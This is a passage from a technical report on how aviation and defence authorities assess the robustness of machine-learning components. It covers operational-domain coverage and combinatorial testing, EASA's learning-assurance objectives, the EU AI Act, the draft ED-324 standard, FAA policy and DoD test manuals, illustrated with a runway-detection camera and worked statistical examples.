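The saving is large because each case covers one combination for all 45 pairs of parameters at once. Any two parameters have 25 combinations, so at least 25 cases are necessary, and a simple construction shows that 50 are enough. Number the intervals 0 to 4 and let a and b take all 25 combinations of these values. Then form six columns, taking remainders after division by five: a, b, a+b, a+2b, a+3b and a+4b. Any two of these columns contain all 25 combinations. Give each parameter a different ordered pair of columns, using the first column for cases 1 to 25 and the second for cases 26 to 50. Any two parameters then have different columns in at least one half of the cases, and that half contains all 25 of their combinations. Six columns give 36 ordered pairs, including those that use the same column twice, so 50 cases would be enough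 even for 36 parameters.

For triples, a random case contains any given combination with probability 1/125. A set of about 1,200 random cases misses, on average, fewer than one of the 15,000 combinations, so at least one set of that size must include them all. Smaller sets may also include them all.

EASA uses more than one standard of coverage. It asks for test data and evidence of stability that cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), but for evaluating a trained model's performance it asks for "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Applicants have to decide how finely to divide each parameter.

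Testing every pair of values is enough if each failure depends on at most two parameters and appears every time the values that trigger it occur together. But a network might fail only on narrow, wet runways with the sun low, which is a combination of three values. Fifty test cases include at most 50 × 120 = 6,000 of the 15,000 possible triples, so they miss at least 60% of them, quite possibly including this one. And if the network fails on only a fifth of the images with a given pair of values, a single test case with that pair will miss the failure four times out of five. It is plausible that failures depend on only two or three parameters in hand-written software whose branches each check a few conditions. A network combines all the pixels of an image in one calculation, so there is no similar reason to expect this of its failures. Developers who test only pairs need evidence from failures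 of their own network that pairs are enough.

### Removing cells that cannot matter

Another way to reduce the count is to show that some cells are irrelevant. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. Developers group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and then work out which of the remaining parameters depend on each other. They remove combinations that are impossible or not critical, divide what remains into intervals, and check which cells their recorded scenarios have reached. Coverage, the fraction of required cells that contain at least one scenario, must equal 1. Developers use a list of the empty cells to choose which scenarios to run next.

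The case study was VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by changing their vertical speed. Its inputs are the relative altitude of the other aircraft (100 intervals), the vertical speeds of both aircraft (32 each), the time to closest approach (60) and the previous advice (9 values). Together they make 55,296,000 cells. By holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignoring the previous advice, the researchers reduced the number to 192,000. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, as well as those in which they were too far apart to meet. If τ is the time to closest approach in seconds, the largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is

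h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3 τ)

because the aircraft can change height by at most 3,200 feet a minute, and a separation of 100 feet or less counts as a near-collision. This left 76,416 cells. A database of 1.97 million recorded states reached 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, and 2,001 of the 76,416, or 2.62%. The scenarios in the database came from earlier studies that did not aim at coverage, so the low percentages are not evidence against VerticalCAS. They do show that a data set can be large and still leave most of a domain empty, since each cell it reached held about 300 states on average.

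Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but this is doubtful because most of the reduction came from setting aside two inputs, both of which may affect the system's advice. Encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart may not be harmless either. If an aircraft is descending away from another one above it, a mistaken instruction to climb could create a risk of collision, and a robustness test should find such mistakes.

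The procedure would also save less effort for the runway camera. Simple equations describe how two aircraft approach each other, but no equation gives the backgrounds that can appear beside a runway. The procedure does not yet handle categories that have no natural order. It lets developers remove very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees, but a robustness requirement exists partly to cover such cases.

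### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from the recordings and compute the ODD from them. Each recorded condition xᵢ receives a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at xᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines these functions into a single score:

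α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. In the main experiment, the researchers set the threshold to exclude at most about 10% of new conditions like those recorded. If developers also supply examples from outside the domain, the method narrows the bell curves near those examples. The researchers did not use neural detectors, because a trained detector would need an ODD of its own.

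The method for deriving ODDs from recorded data was tested on a vertical collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded points, and a horizontal one, with 385,925. The derived ODDs were then compared with the known ODDs. More than 99% of the test points that the derived ODDs accepted belonged to the known ones. But the derived ODDs accepted only 59% of the test points in the vertical system's known ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal system's, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain.

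In another test, the researchers left a region out of the vertical system's data and checked whether each method would wrongly include it. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, accepted 55% of points from the missing region. The new method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the researchers supplied examples from that region.

The method can thus find dependences that experts would struggle to write down. But as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, it shows where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. They have not tested how well it works under distribution shift. Also, if the recordings define the ODD, they cover it almost automatically, so checking them for completeness reveals little. An airline that never recorded snow would get an ODD without snow and no warning of the gap. The method is more informative alongside an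 ODD that experts have written independently, because a disagreement between the two may reveal missing data or a wrong range.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to coverage as evidence of robustness applies however developers count the cells:

1. Coverage counts combinations of the parameters listed in the ODD.
2. Images that agree on every listed parameter can differ in some other property that makes the network fail.
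3. A cell counts as covered even if none of its images has that property.
4. Developers can therefore cover every cell while the network fails in all of them whenever the property appears. Full coverage does not show robustness.

The first premise is true by definition, and the second is hard to deny for a camera. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image, the size in the Daedalean example, consists of 786,432 numbers, and ten parameters leave most of them undetermined. Forest-fire smoke, the earlier example of what EASA calls a novelty, is one property that the parameters don't list.

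How much the third premise matters depends on how developers collect their images. If they sample at random from real operations, an unlisted property appears in the data about as often as in service. Common properties will then be well represented, but those that are rare or confined to a few places may be missing. Suppose one airport in 200 has a solar farm beside the runway, which the network mistakes for pavement. A data set from 40 randomly chosen airports has an 82% chance of including no such airport, even if every cell is full.

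Stefani and colleagues accept this conclusion and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. An empty cell still means that nobody has tested the component in those conditions. How far other measures can make up for an incomplete list is still disputed.

One such measure is expert review. Under objective DA-07, EASA expects specialists in both the aircraft system and the learned component to check that the parameters, their ranges and their dependences are correct and complete. They can draw on accident reports and experience with other cameras, and would probably notice if an ODD omitted dirt on the lens. But specialists tend to list what makes a runway hard for people to see, and a network may rely on features that no pilot would notice. Each added parameter also multiplies the number of cells, and an eleventh with five intervals would raise it to almost 49 million. The 50 cases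 that cover all pairs would still be enough, but only if failures depend on no more than two parameters.

Developers can also search the data for parameters they have missed. They can look for what the images on which the network does worst have in common, or use a discriminator to find unusual images without specifying what makes them unusual. This can reveal a problem that no expert predicted, provided the data contain examples of it. The method of Christensen and colleagues is less useful here because it works with parameters that somebody has already recorded. It can find an unexpected dependence between sun and visibility, but it cannot identify solar farms as a missing parameter if nobody has recorded whether an airport has one.

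The last reply is to monitor the component in service. A monitor that checks only the listed parameters would detect no problem at the airport with the solar farm, but one that compares images with the training data might raise an alarm. EASA allows developers to analyse a new condition and then extend the ODD to include it, which protects later flights. The first aircraft to meet that condition still has to rely on the monitor or a backup.

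## What civil aviation authorities and standards bodies require

EASA's concept paper sets objectives for the operational design domain, the checks on data, and how developers train the model, test it and install it on the aircraft. None of these objectives is legally binding yet, although EASA has begun to turn them into rules.

### Guidance, proposals and rules

EU aviation regulations are binding, and below them EASA publishes specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An applicant can either follow an acceptable means of compliance and expect EASA to accept the result, or propose another method and show that it satisfies the same rule. The concept paper ranks below all of these documents. In Issue 2, published in March 2024, EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first usable set but not yet definitive guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee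 approval.

Issue 2 can still affect a single project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how EASA and one applicant will handle an unusual design feature. The developers of the runway camera could therefore have to meet objectives that are not binding on anyone else.

EASA is writing general rules under a task called RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 2 as the starting point and list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, from initial airworthiness to ground handling. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications for systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September the aviation news site AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.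 A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the rules for each domain, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. EASA planned it for 2026, according to its announcement, reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the responsible person may be remote or absent. EASA calls it the last concept paper in its current plan. The rulemaking is still based on Issue 2, so the objectives described below come from that issue.

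| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding |
| FAA roadmap | August 2024 | Strategy, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal; responses to comments pending in September 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026 | To apply the general specifications to each domain |
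| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Due 31 December 2026 | Draft industry standard |

### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 of that section requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans.

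The article applies only indirectly to an airliner's runway camera. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the European Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components in fields such as airworthiness. This gives the Commission more freedom than a duty to apply the requirements would, so it and EASA can ask for evidence that aviation specialists already know how to judge.

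They will need that freedom, because Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. Nobody can tell from its wording whether a camera that fails on 1% of snowy approaches complies. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" could oblige a developer to keep improving a system that already meets its safety target, whereas a civil safety assessment requires only that failures stay within a tolerable frequency.

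The two sets of requirements also differ on attacks. Article 15 treats inputs designed to fool a model as a cybersecurity matter. EASA's Issue 2 has separate security objectives but also lists adversarial cases among the robustness tests. The developers of the runway camera might therefore use one experiment with an image projected onto a runway as evidence of both security and robustness, and specialists from two departments might judge it by different standards.

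### Which components EASA will accept

EASA sorts applications by how much authority the system has. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action with the system's help. At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. A runway camera that draws a marker on a display is Level 1, and one that guides an autopilot under the pilot's supervision is Level 2. This scale is separate from the development assurance level (DAL), so a Level 1 display can still be safety-critical if the crew has no other source of information.

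For now, EASA will accept supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) only in components with no part at DAL A or B. Its reasons are that experience of the guidance in operation is limited and that some of the harder objectives still lack a means of compliance at the highest levels. EASA will accept learning from unlabelled data no higher than DAL D, partly because methods for bounding the generalisation gap are less mature for this kind of learning. It will not accept models that continue to learn in service.

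These limits rule out the camera that lands an aircraft in fog on its own, and they may also rule out one backed by an independent system. In conventional practice, designers can sometimes give an item a lower DAL because an independent item guards against the same failure. For example, a camera might drop from DAL A to DAL C if it works alongside an independent radio landing aid. EASA says that applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items within a learned component, which appears to rule out this approach until experience has accumulated.

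### Limits that the applicant sets

Sixteen objectives, LM-01 to LM-16, cover the training and verification of the model. LM-01 requires the applicant to describe the model's architecture, and LM-02 requires them to document the training requirements, including "model robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels". EASA gives no figures because it expects the levels to depend on the use. It adds only that the disturbances in a stability requirement should be representative of the operational design domain.

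For the runway camera, developers can derive the limit on pixel error from the allowed error in the aircraft's position. Suppose the sideways error at two kilometres must stay within 6 metres. If the image is 512 pixels wide and spans 30 degrees, one pixel covers about 2 metres at that distance, so all four corners may shift sideways together by about three pixels. At 300 metres from the runway, one pixel covers only 30 centimetres. A single pixel limit for the whole approach would therefore be needlessly strict near the runway or dangerously loose far from it.

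A low average error can hide rare but large errors, so a requirement for this camera should specify how often the error may exceed the limit and in which conditions.

Developers could choose limits that their network already meets. EASA provides some protection against this by requiring the applicant to first record the safety requirements that the wider system places on the learned component. Any limit that does not trace back to those requirements counts as a derived requirement, and the applicant must pass it to the safety assessors and show that it is valid. This works if the assessors know how a pixel error affects a landing. It works less well when developers revise their requirements after each round of training, which EASA's process allows. A reviewer should then ask for the earlier versions as well as the final one, since developers who changed a limit from three pixels to five after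 a bad result need to explain why.

### Generalisation bounds and the test set

Objective LM-04 reads in full: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Such a bound limits the generalisation gap G(f):

P(G(f) < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the accepted probability that the claim is wrong. With ε = 0.3 pixels and δ = 0.001, the developers of the runway camera would claim with 99.9% confidence that the average error on new images exceeds the average error in development by less than 0.3 pixels.

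EASA describes two ways to obtain a bound. The first uses the complexity of the family of models from which training selects, but EASA concedes that for large networks this often gives values too large to be useful. The second uses results on a large, separate test set. Neither method accounts for distribution shift, so a bound calculated from summer flights is not guaranteed to hold in winter.

Under LM-14, the applicant verifies the bound with the test set. This makes sense for a bound based on complexity. But if the bound came from the test set, using the same images again adds nothing, and EASA does not say what the applicant should do instead.

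Between these two objectives, the applicant records the training results and shows that the model family is neither too simple to capture the pattern nor so complex that it fits noise in the training data. Under LM-11, the applicant also analyses the stability of the learning algorithm. Developers can do this by retraining the network from different random starting weights, or with some labels changed, and comparing the results. If five such runs produce networks that give different results for snow, good test results for one of them may be partly due to luck.

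Under LM-09, the central measurement, the applicant evaluates the trained model on the test set and passes the result to the safety assessors. EASA prefers test data from real operations, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of flight. It also warns that returning to an earlier step after a poor result may invalidate the test set. If the runway network fails on snow and its developers use those failures to improve it, the old test images can no longer give a fair estimate, and the developers may have to wait for another winter to collect new ones.

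### Stability and robustness, tested twice

LM-12 calls for evidence of the trained model's stability across the whole operational design domain, under disturbances such as sensor noise. This evidence covers ordinary cases as well as edge cases, corner cases and singular points.

LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. Its tests use edge cases, corner cases and singular points inside the domain (EASA's examples are snow and fog), out-of-distribution inputs, and adversarial cases. The adversarial cases differ most from normal aviation practice. DO-178C testers derive their cases from the requirements, but EASA defines adversarial cases as ones "not based on the requirements" that may still affect the component's behaviour, so someone has to search for weaknesses the requirements do not cover. EASA suggests that an optimisation algorithm could do this, after which developers add the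 inputs it finds to the training data. The retrained network then needs a new search, because success on the old attacks may only mean that it has learned those images.

EASA does not say how many cases are enough or what result counts as a pass. The limits set under LM-02 can define a pass for a snowy image inside the domain, but the applicant has to write a separate requirement for an image outside it, such as returning no position. Without that requirement, no result on an out-of-distribution test would count as a failure, however many tests the applicant runs.

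All of this concerns the network as trained, but the aircraft carries a converted version. Engineers remove the parts that only training needs, translate the network into a format for the aircraft's processor, and may store its weights with fewer digits. An eight-bit weight can take only 256 values. Small rounding differences can change a decision near a threshold. If the network reports a runway whenever a score exceeds 0.500, an image that scores 0.502 on the training computer and 0.498 on the aircraft will produce opposite results.

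EASA separates such changes by their effect. A change that alters the model's behaviour goes back to the training phase, where LM-06 requires the applicant to assess it. Changes during implementation must leave the behaviour the same within stated tolerances. The applicant then repeats most of the tests on the implemented model:

| Evidence | Trained model | Implemented model | Cases EASA lists |
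|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | LM-09 | IMP-08 | The test set |
| Compliance with requirements | LM-10 | IMP-11 | Tests based on the requirements |
| Stability | LM-12 | IMP-09 | Ordinary cases, singular points, edge and corner cases |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | LM-13 | IMP-10 | Edge, corner and out-of-distribution cases; for the trained model, also singular points and adversarial cases |

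EASA does not explain why it left adversarial cases out of the last list. An applicant would be wise to include them anyway, because a pattern that narrowly fails to cause an error in the original network may cause one after rounding.

EASA expects the existing guidance for airborne software to cover most of the code that runs the network, so DO-178C still applies, with some additions for matters such as memory. Graphics processors suit neural networks well, but they have features that existing hardware guidance does not address.

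### What the assurance level changes

For each objective, EASA sets one of three degrees of obligation at each assurance level: the applicant must satisfy the objective with independence, must satisfy it, or may decide whether to do so. The level also affects the data requirements. EASA expects strict independence between data sets for more critical components and suggests that limited overlap between training and test data might be acceptable for less critical ones. However, EASA says elsewhere in Issue 2 that the test set should share no data point with the other sets in any safety-related application, and this stricter position is the safer one to plan for.

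As with conventional software, a higher level requires more evidence, not greater accuracy. Networks at DAL C and DAL D could have the same three-pixel limit, but the DAL C network would need more independent checking.

Several of the methods are unfinished. Issue 2 leaves details on generalisation bounds and robustness in adverse conditions to the MLEAP research project. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project, and EASA's news announcement *Artificial Intelligence* records the publication of their final report.

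### The draft industry standard

Authorities often leave detailed methods to industry standards and then recognise those standards, as they did with DO-178C. ED-324 / ARP6983 is meant to serve the same purpose for learned components. Its draft centres on the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Developers treat the constituent as a single unit for assurance, though it may contain several pieces of software and hardware or be only part of a single piece.

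For the runway camera, the constituent would include the network and the code that crops and rescales each image. The software that converts corners into a position could remain outside it as a conventional item. The new learning process takes over from ordinary system and safety processes at this boundary. If developers draw it too narrowly, the teams on either side could both miss an error in rescaling.

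In an August 2025 presentation of the seventh draft of their standard, SAE International and EUROCAE limited the first issue to supervised learning with models that do not adapt after release. Applicants must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the outcome is higher than DAL C. The committee set the DAL limit and the ban on learning in service to guard against "novelty uncertainties" that could create a risk for the whole aircraft. EASA gives more specific reasons, citing a lack of experience and methods.

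For aircraft, the draft and Issue 2 stop at the same level. Air traffic systems on the ground have their own scale of software assurance levels (SWAL), and for these the draft goes one level further by including SWAL 2, which EASA excludes for now. A supplier of an air traffic tool could therefore follow the standard and still fall outside what EASA says it will accept.

The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying. Other rules therefore govern how the applicant must deal with a projected image that deceives the runway camera.

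Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for working group WG-114 still listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Collections of use cases and other supporting material were to follow by June 2027.

### Can correct software make errors?

The August 2025 presentation makes two statements that are hard to reconcile. It says that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also says that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Conventional engineers would normally call an accepted wrong answer a defect. It is therefore unclear in what sense the runway network is correct if it is allowed to exceed its error limit on one approach in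 a thousand.

The statements may concern different things. "Correct" could mean that the aircraft's processor computes the same function as the trained model, within tolerance. Thresholds would then apply to how well that function finds runways. EASA's objectives separate the two questions in roughly this way. On this reading, the first statement is sound but weak, because a processor can accurately reproduce a bad network.

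Alternatively, "correct" may mean that the model meets its requirements, and the requirements are statistical. A network that must succeed on 99.9% of approaches is then correct even if it fails on the other 0.1%. This definition is also consistent, but it changes the meaning of a failed test. Under DO-178C, a reproducible failure leads to a problem report, which engineers resolve or justify. The presentation allows qualified software to have open problem reports, but it does not specify whether each wrong answer from a network should lead to one.

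Suppose a runway camera fails on six of 10,000 test approaches and passes because the requirement permits ten. If all six failures occurred at the same airport with the sun low behind the runway, the fault is repeatable, and every crew that lands there on a clear evening may encounter it. A safety engineer should want a report on those six approaches even though the total is within the limit.

The committee treats failures of the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as random, which is reasonable. Assessors cannot treat the model's errors this way because every aircraft in the fleet shares them, as with other software. Thresholds are useful as long as applicants set them separately for each condition and investigate clusters of failures. The presentation is a set of slides about a draft, so the finished standard may well be clearer on this point.

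### The position of the US Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the principle that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The roadmap is a strategy and, unlike EASA's guidance, does not list objectives for applicants. In slides for its research advisers, the FAA (2024) dates the roadmap's first release to August 2024 and lists guiding principles that include using existing regulation wherever possible and not personifying AI.

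Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA as placing responsibility on "the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself." A manufacturer therefore cannot excuse a bad landing by saying that the network produced an unexpected output.

The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to adapt. It warns that adaptation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety case. A runway network that adjusted its weights after each landing would soon differ from the one its developers had tested, and the robustness evidence would no longer strictly apply. EASA and the standards committee take a similar position.

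The FAA says on its page about the field, *Technical Discipline*, that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This is compatible with keeping existing regulations, which mostly state the required result, such as how rare a catastrophic failure condition must be. Design assurance is one way to show that result, and the FAA can accept another without changing the rule.

How to certify machine-learning components remains unsettled. In 2024, the news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement towards the end of that year. The statement would ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a route to certification early in development. The FAA also intended to take part directly in these projects because of their "novel or unusual nature". This means negotiating each project separately, which gives the agency flexibility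 but makes it hard for developers to know in advance how much robustness testing will be enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

### Special conditions and the first projects

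An authority can approve a learned component before general rules exist. If existing standards do not adequately cover a novel feature, the authority can write special conditions for that design. These bind the applicant and let the authority gain experience before it writes rules for everyone else.

EASA has been using this route. According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency was working on several certification projects. The work included updates to special conditions for CS-25, the specifications for large aeroplanes. He expected that EASA might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once it entered service.

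That was a forecast, and there is little public evidence that a certificate has been issued. In a paper submitted to a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists its guidance, proposed rules and research. The paper names no approved airborne system and describes the use of AI to assist aircrew as "being explored".

Traffic detection is a sensible place to start. If a camera that only helps the crew notice other aircraft misses one, the pilots can still look outside, and many airliners have a separate collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. A miss may therefore have limited consequences, although crews could come to rely on the camera and look outside less. A runway camera that steers an autopilot leaves less time to notice an error. EASA nevertheless lists both visual landing and traffic detection as use cases,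 according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia.

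## What defence ministries require

Unlike an airline, an air force may have to use a runway where its landing system might not work. A military transport aircraft might use the runway camera to land through dust and smoke on a dirt strip that engineers cleared the week before, while an opponent tries to mislead it. US defence policy requires testers to look for failures in such conditions but leaves the pass marks and much of the method to each programme.

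### Which documents bind a programme

The main binding text on testing is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational and live-fire tests of systems that contain AI. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how well a weapon works against its targets. The manual concentrates on supervised learning. It does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a drone might, for example, learn to fly by trial and error, because test procedures for them are less mature.

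Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 is also binding, but only for weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and for those that engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not cover the runway camera, but it may cover a missile that recognises its target with a similar network. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) reprints the directive's testing rules and recommends their principles for autonomous systems that are not weapons. Both this guidebook and the February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems are only advisory.

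| Document | Force | Main provision on robustness | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding, for weapons | Systems "will go through" realistic testing, which must verify that any AI is "robust according to design requirements" | None in its testing rules |
| Department of Defense, manual of December 2024 | Binding | Testers "must" define when testing is adequate, plan for conditions that push the system beyond its expected limits, and try techniques for defeating AI | None |
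| Department of Defense, guidebook of February 2025 | Advice | Testers should measure average and worst-case performance separately | Left to the mission |
| Department of Defense, guidebook of September 2025 | Advice | Testers should cover normal, abnormal and hostile conditions, and continue after acceptance | Left to the programme |

The directive's phrase "according to design requirements" makes the result depend on what those requirements contain. If they mention only clear daylight, a missile's network could fail in haze and still meet them. The separate duty to test realistically offers some protection, since operational testers who expect haze in the field should include it even if the requirements don't mention it.

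A common threshold would still require judgement. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose contractor is paid for a high probability of detection. The training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the detector unusable. Similarly, if a threshold for the runway camera covered only the share of images in which the camera reports a runway, a network that reports one in every image would meet it.

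### A test set that the developers never see

Many of the manual's requirements concern data. The Department of Defense distinguishes an ordinary test set, which testers share with the developers, from an independent one, which they withhold. The independent set "will have no common instance" with the other sets. It must contain both images like those used in training and new, out-of-distribution ones, to demonstrate robustness to "diverse and changing" conditions. Testers should also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

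The transport aircraft's developers might train the network on paved runways and share a test set of other paved runways. The independent set could add dirt strips, temporary metal surfaces and images taken through a cracked lens cover.

The manual does not fix the proportion of unfamiliar images, so a single score for the whole set would depend partly on how many the testers included. Testers should report results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately. Like any test set, the independent one becomes less useful once developers learn from a model's failures on it. The manual provides for the set to grow over time, which helps if the added images differ from the earlier ones.

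Under the manual, testing of the network alone "may include" an evaluation under adversarial attack. Testing of the network within the complete system "must include" its interactions with other components and with people, and live-fire testing "must" then include several kinds of attack on the AI itself. A programme could therefore leave attacks on the network until late in development, when faults are expensive to correct, although the guidebooks recommend starting earlier.

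### Choosing the conditions to test

The Department of Defense recommends deriving test conditions from the mission. Testers first break the mission into tasks and the system into functions. They then list every input that might matter and every output they will measure, note which inputs they can control on a test range, and build a table of test cases. They use the results of each round of tests to plan the next one.

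The factors include weather (visibility, wind and sun angle), terrain (vegetation, snow and the colour and hardness of the surface), background clutter (vehicles, wildlife and bystanders), and the actions of enemy and friendly forces. Testers may have to vary the number, distance and timing of all these things. The guidebook estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. The runway camera's ten parameters, with five intervals each, gave almost ten million cells. Adding six military factors with five values each, such as smoke density and decoy type, would raise that to about 150 billion.

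Nobody can test so many combinations, so testers need a way to choose among them. One way is a hazard analysis that starts from accidents and works back to the commands and circumstances that could cause them. The guidebook describes a team that applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had completed the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before it flew. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, including inadequate protection against leaving the safe flight envelope, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The method helps testers decide what to test but does not estimate how often a failure will occur, and its results vary with the skill of the people who apply it.

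The manual also requires the Department of Defense's test organisations to account for aspects of a realistic environment that may push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds". However, they are to do this by choosing test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)", so it is unclear whether they must run any tests outside the envelope. A cautious tester would run some anyway, because another provision calls for evaluating whether users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour when it leaves the envelope. The crew of the transport aircraft, for example, should be able to tell that thick dust has made the camera unreliable before they descend too far. Where live tests would be too dangerous, the manual relies on simulation.

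### Why standard test design can miss failures

Military testers often use design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for learning as much as possible from few tests. They choose well-spaced combinations of factors, measure performance at each, and fit a function that predicts performance between them. This works well for many physical systems. A bomb's miss distance, for example, usually changes gradually with the height of release. Where performance changes sharply, as an aircraft's does near the speed of sound, engineers know from physics to expect it.

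The Department of Defense warns that learned models often lack this smoothness. Suppose testers find that the runway camera's average error is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1 pixels when the sun is 10°, 20° and 30° above the horizon. A smooth curve through these points predicts an error of about 1.1 pixels at 14°. But when the sun is between 13° and 15°, the network might mistake reflections from a metal surface for the runway's edge and be wrong by 40 pixels. No theory predicts where such a failure will occur, and it may be in the middle of the operating range. According to the February guidebook, standard test designs therefore tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are.

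It advises testers to characterise average and worst-case performance with different methods. A designed experiment may be adequate for the average, but for the worst case testers need to search for failures between the planned points, using each result to choose the next test. They may also need more test points over a wider range than a conventional design provides.

The September guidebook is more favourable to the standard methods. It recommends design of experiments for exploring a large operating space with fewer resources, and notes that US defence regulations require such scientific test methods. The two positions are compatible if testers apply each method to the part of the system it suits. The aircraft's response to a sideways position error is probably smooth enough for a designed experiment, but the network's response to an image is not.

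The Department of Defense also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier knowledge. This reduces the number of tests needed when conditions stay the same, but it can hide the effect of a change in conditions. If the camera failed on 10 of 1,000 approaches to paved runways and then on 8 of 40 approaches to dirt strips, pooling the results gives a failure rate of 1.7%, although the rate on dirt strips is 20%. Testers who reuse old data have to decide how closely the old conditions resemble the new ones, which they can't determine from the old data alone.

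### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) is an early proposal from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. Its recommendations to defence evaluators treat two uncertainties separately. One arises because the test sample is finite, and the other because nobody knows exactly which distribution of inputs the model will receive.

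Suppose the camera fails on 20 of 1,000 test approaches, or 2%. If those approaches are a random sample of future ones, the true failure rate is between about 1.2% and 3.1%, with 95% confidence. With 100,000 approaches and the same share of failures, the range would narrow to between 1.9% and 2.1%.

Now suppose that 50 of the original 1,000 approaches were dusty and that half of the 20 failures occurred on them. The camera then failed on 20% of dusty approaches and about 1% of the others. If the aircraft moves to a region where 40% of approaches are dusty, the expected failure rate rises to

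0.6 × 1.05% + 0.4 × 20% ≈ 8.6%

This is far outside both ranges, although the network has not changed. Instead of relying on a single distribution, an evaluator can define a set 𝒬 of plausible ones, here all those with between 0% and 40% dusty approaches, and report the worst result:

R_𝒬(f) = max R_Q(f), over all Q in 𝒬

The 20% rate in dust is itself imprecise because it is based on only 50 approaches. The true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%, which puts the rate in the new region between roughly 5% and 14%. Testing more approaches in dust would narrow that range. Narrowing 𝒬 requires different information, such as weather records for the region, and even a perfect estimate of the effect of dust would not show the effect of a kind of smoke that the evaluators left out.

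The later US documents contain parts of this approach. The manual requires both familiar and unfamiliar data, and the February guidebook separates average from worst-case performance. The Department of Defense also refers readers to 2022 work by Soklaski and colleagues, from the same laboratory, for automated searches for failures. But the manual does not require testers to report the two uncertainties separately, so a programme could comply and still present the range from 1.2% to 3.1% as if it covered every deployment.

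### Retesting after a change of model or mission

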